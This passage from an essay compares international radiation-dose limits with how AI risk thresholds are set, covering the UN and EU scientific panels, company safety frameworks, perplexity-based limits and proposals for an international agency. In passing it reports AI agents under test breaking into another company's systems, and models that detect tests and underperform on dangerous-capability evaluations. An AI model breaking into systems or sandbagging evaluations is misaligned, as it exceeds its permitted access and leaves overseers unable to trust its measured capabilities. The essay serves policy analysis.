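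Separating the estimate of risk from the choice of limit seems the most promising change for radiation, because it would keep the ICRP's expertise and let each country's politicians answer for the risk they accept. It would suit rich countries better than poor ones. A health ministry with two radiation specialists may have no good way to estimate local costs, and would probably adopt whichever limit the ICRP preferred, though its parliament would at least see the other options.

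If each country set its own limits, they would be less uniform. If France chose 10 mSv a year for workers and Poland chose 30, a welder who moved between them could exceed the French limit while staying within the Polish one. Employers could still add up doses in the same units. The harder problem is that a country could attract nuclear business by accepting more risk to its workers. Governments could prevent the most extreme cases by agreeing on a maximum through the IAEA and letting each parliament set a lower limit, much as European countries did under the Euratom directive.

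## Scientific panels on AI and the power to set thresholds

No international body limits the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) as the ICRP limits radiation doses. The closest thing to a dose limit is a capability threshold, a point at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. One example is the point at which a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers mostly write these thresholds themselves. Serwer thinks AI needs an expert group like the one that developed around radiation, and the United Nations and the European Union have each created an official scientific panel. Neither panel can set thresholds, but the ICRP has no legal power either, and most countries follow its limits.

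### The UN's forty experts

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and publish an annual report and shorter briefs.

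The resolution calls for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states more directly that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Under this mandate, the panel could tell governments how dangerous it thinks a type of model is, but not how much risk to accept.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel through an open call in the autumn of 2025. According to Inquirer Plus, two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 of them. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to a UN summary of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate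 and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee over what it described as a senior role at a Russian state-owned bank.

The members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, on 1 July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make decisions about AI, but it may arrive too late to act on. The panel found that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share.

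In September 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI published a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The brief is about an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its main finding is that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

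### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

The panel bases its claim to independence mainly on rules about its members. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement, both when they apply and afterwards. They also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN does not review or approve their findings, and the staff who help with drafting are answerable to the panel on matters of substance.

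Outsiders can check very little about the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the July report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. It names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but omits the amounts and conditions of their donations. The researchers, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, stress that these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so they are unlikely to be hostile to it.

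They also ask whether governments can filter the panel's reports, as they can the IPCC's summaries. The panel has a good answer, because no government has to approve its findings. It has a weaker answer on funding. The resolution calls for voluntary contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names without amounts barely meets that description. The ICRP, a much more private body, publishes what each donor gives.

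The panel's industry ties have already caused trouble. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members, out of 40, whose main job is at a large American technology company. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. A link to a company's funder is more remote than a salary from the company, but readers could have judged how close the ties were if the panel had published its members' declarations in July.

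Tucker and colleagues note that the panel criticises companies for assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on companies' own figures for what AI can do. For example, a flyingpenguin blog post, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, traces the panel's claims about one Anthropic model's hacking abilities to two Anthropic web pages and a post by a partner in Anthropic's programme. The food safety panel JMPR faces the same difficulty when it reads manufacturers' studies of pesticides. Without such evidence, the AI panel could say little about the newest models, so it would do better to use it and tell readers which claims come only from a developer.

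Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, doubts that the panel should just keep as far from governments as possible. Governments ignore scientists who seem remote from their concerns, although scientists also lose credibility if they defer to governments. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose advisory link to the panel and more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and on approving reports.

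The two criticisms are in tension, because a panel with stronger links to governments would look less independent to Tucker and colleagues. But both lead to the request that the panel's members agree on how they will weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and publish the answer. Britain asked for this before the panel had met, and Tucker and colleagues were still asking for it in July. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest with the power to exclude members from discussions. The panel could meet most of these requests without new money or a new mandate.

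### What the EU's panel can do

The EU's scientific panel has a more direct route to influence. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". These companies must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The panel advises the European Commission on which models belong in this category. It can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the category but hasn't yet been included.

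The Commission decides what to do with an alert. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a company, but the UN panel has no comparable way to see information that a company keeps private.

The Commission selects the EU panel's members, and its 2025 rules allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of any AI provider, and the Act requires their declarations of interests to be published. These independence and disclosure requirements are stricter on paper than those for the UN panel, the ICRP or WHO's guideline groups. The independence requirement also excludes people who work at the companies that train the largest models, and few others know as much about those models.

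The threshold itself came from politicians. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this quantity as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of pieces of text it learned from. A model with 200 billion values and 10 trillion pieces of text comes to about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just above the line. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the category. The Commission can also change the number, though the European Parliament or the Council of ministers may block the change.

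Elected politicians therefore have more control over this number than they had over the 20 mSv limit for workers, but they have no estimate of the risk it represents. The ICRP can say that 1 mSv adds about 5 chances in 100,000 of serious harm, but nobody can give such a figure for 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The number measures the computation used to train a model, as if a regulator had classified X-ray machines by their electricity consumption. It works as a trigger for closer inspection, which is its only purpose under the Act, but it doesn't mean that the risk from models below it has been judged tolerable.

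### Companies that write their own thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models "would be deemed intolerable" unless the companies reduced those risks. Each company would therefore judge which risks are tolerable as well as assess the risks themselves. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, applies its "High" threshold for biology to a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic training to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

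The UN panel observes that such thresholds "remain defined by the developers, without standardized evaluation or external verification". So far, legislation has formalised this arrangement more than it has replaced it. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. But it leaves large developers to define the thresholds at which a model might contribute to one, and requires them to publish and follow their own frameworks.

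The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is similar. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting in 2024 and 2025. Under the code, a company defines its own tiers for each serious risk and states in advance which tiers it would accept. It has to send its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which can object. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

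The radiologists of 1928 also wrote their own safety rules, but they were the ones getting burns and cancers. An AI company puts strangers at risk if it sets a threshold too high and loses sales to competitors if it sets one too low. This is a stronger conflict of interest than anyone has documented at the ICRP. The companies' partial defence is that nobody else has been willing or able to set the thresholds. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Such evaluators could check whether a company had reached its threshold, but the company would still have chosen the threshold.

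Governments can override the companies, sometimes abruptly. Tucker and colleagues report that an American export-control directive in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days before the government reversed itself. They object that the executive acted at its own discretion, without any process set out in law. The directive also cut off users in other countries, whose governments had no part in the decision.

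### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that developers could share. It is called perplexity, and it gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text before the company trains it for particular tasks. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then over n pieces of text

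loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p<sub>i</sub>, and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Mowshowitz also quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than counting arithmetic operations. Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing, and the EU's threshold does not capture this progress.

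On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a wider proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes its two principles: that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

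Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a company that really stopped at a limit until it had better safeguards would give up a good deal. But if those who set a limit can move it whenever they judge themselves ready, the limit depends heavily on who checks their judgement. In Pachocki's version, each company would individually adopt the common limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone.

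Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, agreed that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable at that stage while its perplexity score stayed the same.

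The ECRR made a similar criticism of the ICRP's averaged doses, but researchers could test that criticism against decades of health data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has comparable data, and both have a commercial interest in which measure is adopted. Still, the two rivals published figures they would normally have kept secret and disagreed publicly about what the figures were useful for. An outside panel could build on that by testing every company's models on the same hidden text.

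### Proposals for an international authority

In a May 2023 article with their colleague Ilya Sutskever, Altman and Brockman suggested a stronger arrangement. They wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, an authority that could inspect the most advanced projects, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their release. The IAEA inspects nuclear material to make sure that governments don't divert it to weapons, but it takes its dose limits from the ICRP, and a similar agency for AI would still need someone to supply the limits it applied.

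Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different model in August 2023. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and each certified country would regulate its own companies. Members could refuse to import goods whose production used AI from uncertified countries. Trade law gave weight to Codex food standards in a similar way, but with a much milder penalty. The dispute over beef hormones suggests that an import ban would turn every threshold into a trade dispute and might not persuade a determined government.

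The UN advisory body that proposed the scientific panel also considered an international AI agency in 2024, but did not recommend creating one yet. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Ressa announced the appeal at the United Nations and Bengio signed it. Both were free to do so because neither had yet joined the panel, but a sceptical government can now point out that the co-chairs of a non-prescriptive panel had already taken a public position on policy.

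### Choosing members, paying them and printing their disagreements

The table compares the ICRP with the UN panel and with the companies' present thresholds.

| | ICRP | UN panel | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Sitting members | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Management |
| Who pays | Mostly governments, with some industry money | Three governments and a private fund so far | The company |
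| What happens to dissent | One agreed text | One text that reflects a "broad consensus" | Seldom public |
| Who estimates the risk | The ICRP, drawing on UNSCEAR | The panel | The company |
| Who chooses the limit | The ICRP recommends, governments decide | Nobody on the panel | The company |

The UN panel has the best selection method, because sitting members do not choose their successors. However, the General Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject one person without voting against the other 39. British members of parliament had the same problem with the radiation regulations. An early draft of the resolution included an independent committee to help oversee appointments, but the final version does not. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights group, called the committee's replacement with a more state-centred process a clear regression. The ICRP's record suggests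 that how members are chosen matters less for competence than for trust, since critics can always suspect that a closed selection screened out dissenters.

Scarce expertise is a bigger problem for AI than for radiation. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN panel's report, whereas governments fund the main research on the atomic bomb survivors. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so an expert's savings may depend on where a threshold is set. A threshold that slowed every company would unite them against it, much as a stricter dose limit would unite nuclear operators, but one set just above what the leading company had already built might benefit that company.

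The UN panel's members are unpaid, and AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* casts doubt on whether scientists from poorer countries can spare the time. Unlike the ICRP's elected bodies, the UN panel has African members, from Senegal, Nigeria, Uganda and several other countries. Whether they can contribute as much as colleagues at rich universities or technology companies will depend partly on who pays for their time.

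CERRIE's experience with dissent applies even more strongly to AI. The UN panel is supposed to document disagreements as well as consensus, but its first report offers a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Tucker and colleagues found that this approach played down the differences between members. Most mainstream estimates of radiation risk lie within a factor of about four of the ICRP's, but estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary far more. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent usually put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5%, but more than a third put it at 10% or higher and many thought it negligible. A single agreed sentence can't convey that range, so the panel should let members publish short dissents without the majority's permission.

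Readers also need to know how the panel decides what to emphasise. Tucker and colleagues ask why it gave so much space to frontier models and catastrophe and so little to the harms that existing systems do to many people. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* blames this emphasis on Bengio's long-standing concern with existential risk. The panel may well have chosen correctly, since a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a great deal of ordinary harm. But that depends on how one weighs rare disasters against common harms, and even a non-prescriptive panel has to make that value judgement before it starts writing.

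### A risk estimate without exposure data

The ICRP could relate its dose limits to a level of risk because it had an estimate of the added risk per millisievert. No such estimate exists for the worst risks from AI. Researchers have no agreed unit of exposure, and there has been no catastrophe whose survivors they could study to estimate how risk rises with exposure.

A good safety record says surprisingly little. Suppose that companies release n models and none causes a catastrophe. If each had the same independent chance p of causing one, the highest value of p compatible with that record at 95% confidence is

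p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

After 100 safe releases of AI models, the risk from each release could still be as high as 3%. To show that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, companies would need about 300,000 safe releases. Weinberg's calculation about rare reactor accidents had the same problem. It is worse for AI because each new model is more capable than the last, so earlier models may be a poor guide to its risk.

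AI risk is also harder to measure than radiation. The UN panel reports that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and may then perform worse on tests of dangerous abilities, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. The risk also depends on which tools a model can use, who has access to it and how well the safeguards work. A threshold based on capability alone would therefore treat two companies' equally capable models the same, even if they created very different risks.

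Tests of parts of the problem are still useful. Researchers can measure whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, how often it disobeys instructions, or how quickly monitors detect this. Engineers estimate reactor risks this way, by combining the failure rates of many components. However, they can test a pump thousands of times, and an AI model might try to get around safeguards, which a pump cannot do. If a panel multiplied several uncertain AI probabilities, the result would look more precise than it is, and politicians might copy it.

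Some harms from AI are much easier to count. The UN panel reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. Researchers could compare chatbot users with similar non-users, though lonely or distressed people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. For fraud, suicide or errors in medical advice, a panel could eventually publish a table like the one the EPA prepared for arsenic, with the likely harm and cost of several possible rules. Politicians would then choose among the rules. The experience of the older bodies applies well to these harms.

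Separating the risk estimate from the choice of threshold is just as desirable for catastrophic risks, but harder. When there is little evidence, the standard of proof nearly determines the threshold. Someone who requires proof of danger before setting a threshold will set none, while someone who requires proof of safety will forbid almost everything. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's view that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That is a scientific claim, and governments must still decide whether to require such a guarantee. A panel could help by giving a range of probabilities, naming the members who hold each view, and stating what evidence would change their minds.

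The speed of AI progress makes thresholds harder to set. The ICRP's last two sets of general recommendations came 17 years apart. According to a study that the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 35 to 500 times longer over one three-year term of the panel. A numerical threshold could be obsolete before the body setting it finished consulting. That body might do better to agree on a procedure for revising the threshold, with an expiry date so that an outdated number doesn't stay in use out of habit.

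### How advice on AI could become law, and who could refuse it

The UN panel could acquire authority despite its non-prescriptive mandate. The ICRP also only gives advice, but its limits spread partly because they were numbers that a ministry could copy into a regulation. As long as the UN panel publishes only assessments, officials will find little in its reports to copy. If it endorsed a particular test or measure, a government could write that into law and say that the scientists had chosen it.

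The EU's code of practice has a shorter path into law. It is voluntary now, but the AI Act lets the Commission approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. Doing so would give legal force to a method for setting thresholds that outside experts drafted and companies apply, without a vote in any national parliament. World trade rules could add some pressure, because the WTO's agreement on technical regulations calls for governments to use relevant existing international standards. However, the agreement covers goods, and lawyers could argue about how far it reaches AI services.

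Small countries would probably follow whatever threshold emerged. The UN panel reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A minister in such a country would be in the same position as a minister with two radiation specialists and an ICRP report. Japan's experience after Fukushima suggests that the minister may also find it convenient to call the decision scientific. A parliament can guard against that by asking what risk the threshold is meant to allow, even if nobody knows the answer.

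A country's refusal to adopt an international limit has very different consequences for AI than for radiation. When the United States kept its higher dose limit, the extra risk fell on its own workers. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%, according to the UN panel's report. If either country rejected a threshold, its companies could build a model whose failure or misuse harmed people everywhere. The American delegate who opposed the panel's appointment told the UN that the United States "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", Inquirer Plus reported. An ICRP for AI could therefore persuade nearly every government and still have no effect on most of the risk.

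Stricter countries would have some freedom to set their own limits, as Italy and Switzerland did with phone masts. They could ban companies from selling a model at home, though this would slow their access to useful technology. Such a ban would also protect them less than a limit on the power of phone masts, which lowers exposure nearby, because someone abroad could still use a dangerous model banned in Italy to attack an Italian hospital's computers.
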